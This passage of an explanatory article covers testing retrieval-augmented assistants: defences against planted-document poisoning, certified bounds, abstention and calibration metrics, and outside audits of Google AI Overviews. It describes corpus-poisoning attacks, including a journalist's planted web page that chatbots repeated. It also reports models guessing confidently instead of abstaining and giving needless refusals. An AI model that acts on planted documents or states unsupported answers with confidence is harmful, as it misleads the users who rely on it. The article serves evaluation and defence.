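| None | 61 | 26 | 46 | 67 | 31 | 45 |
| TrustRAG | 65 | 62 | 3 | 51 | 49 | 6 |
| RAGForensics | 41 | 41 | 7 | 60 | 58 | 3 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 66 | 9 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 | 53 | 49 | 1 |

All four defences reduced attack success to below 10%, but their effect on accuracy for untouched questions depended on the model. RobustRAG slightly improved Mistral-7B's accuracy and lowered Vicuna-7B's by 19 points. RAGForensics lowered Mistral-7B's by 20 points and Vicuna-7B's by 7. An assessor therefore can't rely on a test with one model to show how much a defence will reduce another model's accuracy.

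With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG lost 14 points of accuracy on untouched questions and gained 18 on attacked ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about 44% of all questions. It may still be worth using below that level, since a wrong answer that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but deciding that requires weighing the two kinds of error.

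Defences also take time. RobustRAG took 26 to 27 seconds per answer and PRA-RAG about 6. Filters that rely on what the model learned in training do poorly on subjects it learned little about, as Tan and colleagues point out, and an unpublished staff handbook is one such subject.

The easiest defence may be to control who can add documents. Few researchers have studied it. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that start by altering the collection, but only four defences that act at that point. If the leave assistant searches only approved handbook pages, it can't retrieve an employee's wiki page, though the people who approve the pages could still plant a document.

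### What a provable bound covers

A defence that stops known planted documents may fail once attackers adapt, so some researchers prove guarantees that hold whatever the planted documents contain. RobustRAG can certify a question by proving that the answer stays correct as long as the number of planted passages is within a set limit. Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69–71% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 31–38% on the open version of the same set. These figures assume that genuine evidence outweighs the planted evidence among the retrieved passages.

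PRA-RAG's bound is a different kind of guarantee. The system retrieves $K$ passages, forms every possible group of $n$ of them, and represents each group as a vector. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one group and contains more than half of all the groups, and it answers from the group at the centre. With eight passages and groups of three, there are 56 groups. One planted passage appears in 21 of them, so the other 35 are clean and form a majority. In general, with $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the method requires

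$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

For the proof, let $R$ be a radius large enough that a ball around the original choice still contains more than half of the groups after any permitted attack. The ball around the new choice is no larger and also contains more than half of them. Two majorities of the same groups must share at least one member, so the angle between the two centres is at most $2R$. The practical version finds the ball approximately, and its limit is three times an estimated radius.

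The majority condition is hard to meet. With two planted passages out of eight, only 20 of the 56 possible groups of three are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. To tolerate the five planted texts used in PoisonedRAG, a system using groups of three would have to retrieve at least 26 passages. Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments with eight passages and a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages. If they rounded up to two, those experiments did not meet the conditions of their proof.

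Even when the condition holds, the bound limits how far the selected vector can move but doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The average certified limit on Natural Questions was 1.23 radians for Mistral-7B and 1.74 for Vicuna-7B, or about 70 and 100 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero, so the limit for Vicuna-7B allows the selected text to become unrelated to the original. To conclude that the selected group is clean, the researchers also assume that clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart, which a well-written forgery is designed to prevent. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the 1% attack success rates, which were measured in experiments.

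### From the laboratory to the open web

Most of these experiments use about a hundred fixed questions that the attacker knows in advance, and the researchers insert the documents themselves. On the open web, an attacker has to get a page indexed and ranked without knowing what users will type, so laboratory success rates could be too high. They could also be too low, because the test questions have genuine answers in the collection, while many subjects on the web have almost no pages to compete with a planted one.

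Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried this on public products and described the test in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published a post on his little-visited website, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", that cited the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. Frank Landymore reported for the news site Futurism that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then gave users answers about how good Germain was at eating hot dogs.

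Germain needed only one page and no knowledge of the retriever. But Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, which made it easy to dominate. The page was therefore easy to get retrieved and believed, since the retriever had little else to return and the model had no contrary evidence. The test shows that public products can fail in this way, but a false claim about a well-documented subject would have had to compete with genuine pages.

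An assessor can measure how much that competition matters by sorting the test questions according to whether several genuine documents answer them, only one does, or none do. For the leave assistant, the last group might include a question about jury service abroad, which the handbook doesn't mention. A planted wiki page would then be the only source, and a defence based on voting would have no genuine answer to count against it. The assessor should plant the false documents in a private copy of the collection so that no real user sees them.

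## Testing whether the system declines when it should

If the handbook doesn't mention jury service abroad, the leave assistant should say so instead of inventing a rule. Declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient is called abstaining, and it is one way of failing safely. For other questions, it would be better to ask for a missing detail, correct a false premise or report that the sources disagree.

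### The questions to ask

The table shows the kinds of test item an assessor needs, using a handbook that gives full-time staff 25 days.

| Item | Example for the leave assistant | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | "Do I get paid leave for jury service abroad?" | Say that the handbook doesn't cover it |
| Withheld passage | "How many days can I carry over?", without the page that states the limit | Say that it can't find the limit |
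| Missing detail | "How much leave do I get?", from someone who may work part-time | Ask how many days a week the person works |
| False premise | "When does the cut to 20 days take effect?" | Point out that the entitlement is still 25 days |
| Outdated evidence | Last year's handbook says 22 days and this year's says 25 | Give the current figure |
| Conflicting evidence | Two current pages give different figures | Give both and say that they disagree |
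| Answerable control | "How many days can I carry over?", with the page present | Answer the question |

The test needs answerable control questions, because an assistant that declined every question would fail safely on most of the other items. The controls should look as much like the unanswerable questions as possible, or the system could tell the two apart by their style. A good way to achieve this is to ask the same question with and without its supporting page. Before withholding a page, the assessor should check that the same fact doesn't appear elsewhere in the collection. If the contract also allows the assistant to answer from general knowledge, the assistant need not decline merely because a page is missing.

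### Coverage, error and needless refusal

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. An assessor has to report them together, because a system can make very few errors by answering only the easiest questions.

The main measure on unanswerable questions is abstention recall, the share that the system declines. The needless refusal rate is the share of controls that it declines. Many studies instead report abstention precision, the share of refusals that were justified, but this depends on the proportion of test questions that are unanswerable. Suppose the leave assistant declines 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and 20 of 100 controls. Its precision is 70 out of 90, or 78%. If only 5% of employees' real questions are unanswerable, it will rightly decline 35 of every 1,000 questions and needlessly decline 190. Its precision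 will then be 16%, although its needless refusal rate will still be 20%.

### When an answer is worth giving

Whether a system should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points and an abstention earn 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

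If a wrong answer about leave does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then $c = 4$ and the assistant should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

Suppose each wrong answer carries a penalty of $c = 4$ points. A system that answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 850 right scores $850 - 4 \times 150 = 250$. A system that answers 800 and gets 740 right scores $740 - 4 \times 60 = 500$. The second system is the better choice at this penalty, even though its plain accuracy is only 74%, against 85% for the first. If the two are the same model with and without the option to abstain, the model would have got 110 of the 200 declined questions right. That is 55%, well below the 80% at which answering breaks even. Answering everything would score higher only if $c$ were below about 1.2.

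Abstaining may also have a drawback, such as the time an employee spends asking the personnel department. If each abstention lowers the score by $d$ points, the threshold falls to $(c-d)/(1+c)$. With $c = 4$ and $d = 0.5$, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above 70%.

The 800 questions in the example give one point on a risk-coverage curve. To draw the curve, an assessor sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate as the system answers more of the questions. The table shows the rest of the invented example.

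| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error among answers | Score with $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 392 | 8 | 2.0% | 360 |
| 600 | 576 | 24 | 4.0% | 480 |
| 800 | 740 | 60 | 7.5% | 500 |
| 900 | 800 | 100 | 11.1% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 15.0% | 250 |

Going from 600 to 800 answers adds 164 right and 36 wrong. That is 82% right, just above the threshold, so the score still rises slightly. Only 60 of the next 100 answers are right, so the score drops.

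Applying the threshold directly requires a calibrated confidence score, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, the assessor groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

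where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. If the leave assistant is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the rule will tell it to answer, and it will lose half a point per question on average.

Good calibration isn't enough to decide which answers to withhold. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 85% and is right 85% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The risk-coverage curve would show this, because the error rate would be about the same at every level of coverage.

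### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Under ordinary accuracy, $c$ is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and a system should answer however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why language models still state falsehoods confidently. They compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher on any test that marks answers only as right or wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such marking and gave no credit for "I don't know".

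"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Adding retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever a search fails.

The paper proposes stating the threshold in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, which is the rule above solved for $c$. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) An assessor can put the same questions to the leave assistant with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. If it follows the instructions, it will decline more questions as the threshold rises, and fewer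 than 10% of its answers will be wrong at the 90% threshold.

Mathematically, guessing is the best way to score well on these tests. This doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to score well on them. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different incentives.

### From SQuAD 2.0 to AbstentionBench

Researchers studied abstention well before chatbots became common. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD dataset. Crowd workers wrote them to resemble the answerable ones, so a model could no longer do well by always copying the most plausible phrase from the paragraph.

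In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang tested models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. The models were overconfident on the unfamiliar ones, so the researchers trained a separate calibrator to predict when the QA model would be wrong. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions using the calibrator, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities.

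*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. They cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, and details missing from either the context or the question. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

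The results varied widely between datasets. Models declined nearly every question in one set of questions whose answers are unknown, and almost none in MediQ, a medical set. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. More accurate models tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. These questions need care when testing a RAG system, because its search may find the new answer, and declining would then be a mistake.

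Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average in two comparisons between a reasoning model and the model it came from. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Assessors should therefore mark the final answer, which is what the user will act on.

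Kirichenko and colleagues also provide some of the evidence that the argument about incentives lacked. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released copies from each stage of training, and the models got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Other things changed at that stage too, so this result supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

The models in the study, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have long been superseded, so the scores are no guide to current products. The marking was also imprecise, because the small language model that judged whether each response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudged abstentions and answers at the same rate, a system that declined 95% of unanswerable questions would appear to decline only 84%. The definition of abstention was broad and included answers with caveats.

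A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals. Anyone assessing the leave assistant can try this before concluding that the underlying model is unsuitable, provided they rerun the controls.

### Questions with a missing detail

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models whose weights anyone can download: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and two Gemma models, one from the third generation with 27 billion parameters and one from the fourth with 31 billion. Each model received 142 factual questions, both in full and with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Since each question served as its own control, differences in difficulty between questions couldn't explain the results.

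| Outcome, in per cent | Full question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7 | 33.7 |
| Error among answers given | 39.1 | 52.0 |

The models asked for the missing detail only about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were more likely to be wrong, although wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions. Even with $c = 1$, they would have done slightly better by asking for clarification every time. Only 27 of 471 answers to the shortened questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

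These figures may underestimate how often the models would ask in a normal conversation. The researchers instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage questions, and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Some shortened questions still contained strong clues to the answer.

A marking error nearly hid this result. Two raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the sample they both marked, but both had been counting requests for clarification as wrong answers. They agreed so often because they were applying the same wrong rule. An audit corrected 238 labels on the shortened questions. These account for all but one of the 239 abstentions in the final results, and the remaining one was an empty reply. For the leave assistant, the assessor should decide in advance how to mark replies such as "The handbook doesn't say, but it's probably 25 days", and then read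 a sample from every category.

Cautious wording was a poor predictor of errors, with an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues also found no reliable difference in hedging between wrong answers to the full questions and wrong answers to the shortened ones. Raters had difficulty deciding what counted as a hedge. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.498 at first, and reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and marked the responses again.

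### False premises in a RAG system

A false premise in a question can skew retrieval before the model has read anything. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. A retriever that looks for similar text may return pages claiming that it does, and the model may then answer as if the claim were true. An assessor can find out which component is at fault by searching with a neutral question, such as whether shark cartilage has any effect on tumours, and giving the model those passages with the original question.

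Liu and colleagues generate test questions by having a language model insert a false belief into an ordinary question. The rewritten question must keep the same correct answer and must not contain words like "actually" that would signal the error. For example, "How tall is Mount Everest?" becomes "As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest?"

This design makes marking easy, since the original answer is still correct. But a system could give Everest's height, get full marks and leave the user believing that Everest is the shortest peak, so correcting the premise should earn a separate mark. Test sets also need questions like the one about shark cartilage, where the only correct answer is to reject the premise. Questions with true premises, such as "As the highest peak in the Himalayas, how tall is Mount Everest?", make good controls because they show whether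 the system disputes true premises as well as false ones.

As a defence, they trained a small model to score each retrieved passage. To produce the training scores, they gave a larger model each passage with several biased versions of a question and recorded the share it answered correctly. In use, the system abstains when every passage scores below a set threshold. The researchers report that this method is more accurate than standard retrievers on misleading questions and that the scores help decide when to abstain. The defence has the same gap as the test, because its training counts an answer as right even if the answer leaves the premise uncorrected.

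### How retrieved passages change confidence

An ideal RAG system would become more confident when it receives the right passage and less confident when it receives a poor one. Models only partly behave this way. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, a 2026 study, examined questions that models could answer correctly both with and without relevant documents, and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in the answer. Relevant documents reliably raised confidence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions, they did so for none of the three models, and measured confidence fell for two of them.

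*URAG* (2026) tested the effect of poor passages by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten the retriever had returned. Accuracy and certainty both fell sharply on two of three tasks. The fall in accuracy is a fault, but it is better that certainty fell too, because this gives the system some basis for abstaining.

*I Don't Know* (2026) added a step in which a RAG system assesses its own uncertainty before answering. The table shows how many of 30 questions each system answered confidently. The extended systems for the two models use different versions of the method.

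| System | Relevant passages | Incomplete passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, standard | 22 | 19 |
| GPT, extended | 12 | 6 |
| Mistral, standard | 19 | 8 |
| Mistral, extended | 11 | 3 |

The extra step made both models more cautious in every condition. It also helped GPT distinguish good evidence from bad, since the gap between the columns grew from three questions to six. With Mistral the gap shrank from eleven to eight, and much of the added caution may have been needless. In 720 runs the step never replaced one answer with another, so it affected only whether the system committed to an answer. With irrelevant passages, the systems expressed uncertainty in 234 of 240 runs. Incomplete passages are evidently the harder test, and the leave assistant will often retrieve them, for example by finding the rule for full-time staff but not the one for part-time staff.

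### Do explanation signals predict errors?

The answering rule requires an estimate of $p$, and a model's own confidence is an unreliable estimate. Explanation methods offer other signals. For example, an answer may deserve less trust if the leave assistant gives the same answer without any passages, or cites a page that doesn't support it. The question is whether such signals predict errors better than confidence does.

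Yu and colleagues compared several signals on the medical dataset they used to test their internal monitor. A measure based on the model's word probabilities had an AUC of 0.722. Asking the model ten more times and checking whether the answers agreed had an AUC of 0.871, but took about 28 seconds per question. The monitor and the GPT-4o judge, which both compare the answer with the passages, had AUCs above 0.94.

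This result favors checking the evidence, but only for detecting answers that contradict their passages, which may not be wrong. A model can remember a fact correctly and cite the wrong page, or give a wrong answer that its source fully supports because the page is out of date or an attacker wrote it. The monitor also did less well on subtler cases. On questions that need several documents, it separated supported answers from contradicted ones with an AUC of about 0.99 for two Llama models, but this fell to 0.82 and 0.86 when the passages gave weak or incomplete support.

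Ye and colleagues found that attributions beat confidence at predicting how a model would react to an edited input, which is also different from predicting whether its original answer was right. So these results give good reason to use explanation signals to detect unsupported answers, but much weaker reason to prefer them for detecting wrong ones. Detecting unsupported answers may be enough for the leave assistant. Its contract requires every answer to follow from the handbook, so an unsupported answer breaks the contract even if it is correct.

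*AB-RAG* (2026) combines both kinds of signal in a weighted sum of the model's certainty, the agreement between answer and evidence, and how clearly the retriever separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The total lies between 0 and 1 but isn't necessarily a probability, so it needs calibrating before it is compared with $c/(1+c)$. Because the signals are added together, an answer with high model certainty but little support from the evidence may get the same score as one that is moderate on both, though only the first suggests that the model isn't using the handbook.

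An assessor can settle the question for a particular system with a few hundred answers that a person has marked right or wrong. For each answer, they record the model's confidence, how often repeated runs agree, whether the citations support the answer, and whether it stays the same when the passages are removed. They then draw a risk-coverage curve for each signal and for combinations of them, fitting any weights on one half of the answers and testing on the other. In the invented example, a signal that left 50 wrong answers among the 800 instead of 60 would raise the score from 500 to 550. Detecting an improvement this small takes a large sample, because with 400 answers in the test half it would amount to 25 errors instead of 30, which could easily be chance.

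## Auditing a live system from outside

Most people who have to judge a search assistant see only its web page. They can still estimate how often its answers are right and how often its sources support them by asking questions, saving the answers and opening the links.

### The procedure

1. Draw questions at random from a record of what people ask. For the leave assistant, this could be a year of emails to the personnel department.
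2. Fix the date, account, place and settings, and write them down.
3. Ask each question more than once.
4. Save the whole answer and every cited page at the same moment.
5. Give each answer two separate marks, one for whether it is right and one for whether the cited pages support it.
6. If a model does the grading, have people regrade a sample of its verdicts.

Random sampling lets the assessor state a margin of error. If a product answers 91% of 400 random questions correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 88% and 94%. The margin covers only chance, so it doesn't account for differences between the test questions and those that users ask. Rare questions on which a mistake would do great harm need a separate sample, with its own result.

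Search results vary with the user's location and history. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the summaries that Google puts above its search results. They sent every search from Northern Virginia through a new browser profile with no cookies, so their findings apply to searches from the United States by someone with no history. Google may also use more than one model to write the summaries. Digi24's *Rezumatele generate de IA de la Google oferă „milioane de răspunsuri eronate”* reports, citing Google's comments to the technology site Ars Technica, that Google uses the faster Gemini Flash models more often than its most accurate one. An outside audit therefore describes the product on the dates it was tested, and its findings can't easily be attributed to a particular model.

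**Repeating questions.** Xu and colleagues' data contain 17,867 pairs of identical searches made on different days. In 96% of pairs, either both searches produced an Overview or neither did. When both did, the wording was identical only 0.06% of the time, and the two sets of links overlapped about as much as two lists of eight that share two links. Many of these searches were about the news, so some answers changed because the facts did. Repeating a question within the hour separates the product's own variation from changes in the world.

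Repeats add less precision than new questions. If an assessor asks $n$ questions $m$ times each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between marks for the same question, the answers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 questions, five repeats and a correlation of 0.6, the 500 answers are worth only 147. The reason to repeat is that averages hide how errors are distributed. One product might be right 80% of the time on every question, and another always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Asking again would often expose a mistake by the first product but never by the second.

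**Saving the evidence.** After the Guardian reported misleading health advice in AI Overviews, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. A saved copy of the full answer, including the part behind "Show more", prevents that dispute. Saving the cited pages when the answer appears is just as important. In the category that includes weather, Xu and colleagues' checker found support for only 48% of claims, mainly because their crawler often fetched the forecast pages hours or days after the Overview appeared.

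An answer and its source need separate marks, because an answer can be wrong even when its source is right. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. A single mark for quality would not distinguish this from a right answer with a useless link, and the two faults need different fixes.

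### Two audits of news answers

In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes their method. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into every tool, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, so the task was possible.

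The tools were generally bad at declining to answer, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Some invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, which could simply be because they declined less often.

Few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt, so the test can't establish how often the tools get ordinary news questions wrong. Its advantage is that every query has one correct answer that anyone can check. Each tool answered 200 queries, but these carry less information than 200 unrelated queries would, because a tool that can't reach one publisher's site may fail on all ten of its articles. The products have also changed a great deal since the test.

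The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a larger study in October 2025. Its figures appear in the Greek news report *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, from Reporter.gr. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed each answer's accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context.

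At least one serious problem appeared in 45% of answers: 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% contained major inaccuracies or outdated information. In one case, Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it did not account for the May 2025 vote. No assistant refused to answer a question, although assistants had refused some in earlier research, such as the BBC's own test that February.

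The 45% includes serious problems other than inaccuracy, so reading it as the share of false answers would more than double the rate of serious inaccuracy. It also averages four very different products. Gemini had serious problems in 76% of its answers, and if each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

Broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so replications by other organisations are useful. The Polish readership research body PBC presented one in January 2026, and *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results. But PBC also works on behalf of the press, and a replication that uses the same criteria will be as strict as the original.

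### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions with short answers. Its software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the linked passages. Oumi used one language model to check whether the answer was right and another, its own HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each claim. It ran the test on 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the Overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

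Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The Star states clearly that these are shares of correct answers, but some coverage, including Sims's *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, wrongly gives the 37% and 56% as shares of all searches.

Combining the figures gives the share of all Overviews that were both right and fully supported:

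$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.37) = 0.54 \qquad\qquad 0.91 \times (1 - 0.56) = 0.40$$

The second result is close to the 39% that Oumi reports. By this measure, the product got worse while its accuracy improved. But Oumi checked each claim only against the linked passage and the page's title and address, so a fact stated elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported. If Google began linking to shorter passages between the two tests, the figure could have risen even if the Overviews followed their sources just as closely.

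### Google's objections

A Google spokesman, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. If 3% of them were wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 88% to 94%, instead of the reported 91%, depending on whether the Overviews had repeated the benchmark's mistakes or been marked wrong for avoiding them. Such errors matter much less for the finding on support, which comes from comparing an answer with its links.

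Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a version with about a quarter of the questions and with checked answers. Oumi replies that a Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points. That comparison covers models, but the dispute is about a search product. Since the verified questions come from the original set, Oumi could settle the point by rescoring the answers it already has.

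Google's other objection, that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for, is stronger. Fewer than 8% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected were worded as questions. SimpleQA's questions are hard, which probably makes the Overviews look worse than they would on everyday questions. But SimpleQA questions also always have a single settled answer, and real searches often don't. The accuracy of AI Overviews in general could therefore be higher or lower than 91%.

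The objection most weakens the estimates that news outlets based on the test. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. Sims estimates more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or about 1.4 billion a day, which effectively assumes that every search produces an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of them do and gets 616 million a day. If Overviews appear in 13.7% of searches, as Xu and colleagues observed, the same calculation gives about 170 million a day. All three estimates also apply an error rate from difficult trivia to all searches, including those for shops and football scores.

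### The study behind the November 2026 report

On 2 November 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost reported that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacks support from the cited sources (Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*). The article's figures and themes match the study that Xu and colleagues presented at a conference in October.

Over 40 days from 13 March 2026, they ran 55,393 searches taken from Google's public list of trending topics. An Overview appeared in 7,583 cases. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each Overview into separate claims, about 13 on average, and compared each one with the full text of every cited page. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support:

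- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources named. Such a claim may well be true.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
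- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

This sample is closer to real use than SimpleQA, but trending searches aren't typical either. Sport made up 51% of them, while health produced only 74 Overviews. Health claims had the highest support rate of any category, at 94.8%, but a sample this small is weak evidence about the many medical questions that never trend.

The crawler also skipped social media and video sites, which supply about 14% of the links, so some claims may have had support that it didn't collect. Xu and colleagues calculate that if all the affected claims were supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That figure is too low by their own definitions, because a claim that one page contradicts and a video supports would move to the group in which sources disagree, and that group still counts as unsupported. Removing only the claims that no page mentioned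 lowers the unsupported share to about 6.7%.

### Why the figures differ so widely

The two studies examined the same product within about three months of each other, and the failure rates they found range from 3% to 61%.

| What counts as a failure | Share of what | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited page contradicts the claim | Claims | 3% | Xu and colleagues |
| The answer to the question is wrong | Overviews | 9% | Oumi |
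| The full cited pages don't support the claim | Claims | 11% | Xu and colleagues |
| The full cited pages don't state the claim directly | Claims | 15% | Xu and colleagues |
| The linked passages don't support the claim | Claims | 33% | Oumi |
| At least one claim lacks support | Correct Overviews | 56% | Oumi |
| At least one claim lacks support | Overviews | 58% | Xu and colleagues |
| The answer is wrong or at least one claim lacks support | Overviews | 61% | Oumi |

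The measured failure rate depends most on whether claims or whole Overviews are counted. Only 11% of claims lack support, but 58% of Overviews contain at least one unsupported claim. With 13 claims per Overview, that figure would be 78% if the failures were independent. It is lower because unsupported claims tend to occur together. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim, even if each claim is equally reliable.

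The failure rate also depends on what counts as support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim even if the source backed it only in broader terms, and counting those claims as failures raises their failure rate from 11% to 15%. They also read whole pages, whereas Oumi read only the linked passages. This probably explains part of the gap between 11% and 33%, but the questions and judges also differed, so the size of that part is unknown.

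The two studies' figures per Overview nearly agree, at 58% and about 60%. Their figures per claim are far apart, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. It still weakens Google's objection on sourcing, since incomplete support was also common in real people's searches.

The right row depends on the contract. The leave assistant's contract applies to whole answers, so its assessor should count answers. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a single sentence should count claims.

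### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Critics asked Oumi how one AI system could validly grade another. It can, if the assessor knows how often the judge is wrong and corrects for it. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the judge accepts, $s$ the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the true accuracy is $p$, then

$$a = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

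Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. These rates are invented. An observed accuracy of 91% then implies

$$p = \frac{0.91-0.10}{0.95-0.10} = 0.953$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 953 are right, and the judge accepts 905 of those. It also accepts 5 of the 47 wrong ones, for a total of 910 accepted. More than half of the 90 answers it rejects are right.

The table shows the corrected accuracy, in per cent, for the same observed 91% and other invented rates.

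| Right answers accepted | No wrong answers accepted | 10% of wrong answers accepted | 30% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 95% | 95.8 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| 99% | 91.9 | 91.0 | 88.4 |
| 100% | 91.0 | 90.0 | 87.1 |

When most answers are right, the result depends mainly on how often the judge accepts right answers. If the judge accepted only 90% of them, the formula would give an accuracy above 100%. This impossible result means that the estimated rates are off or that the observed score is too high by chance.

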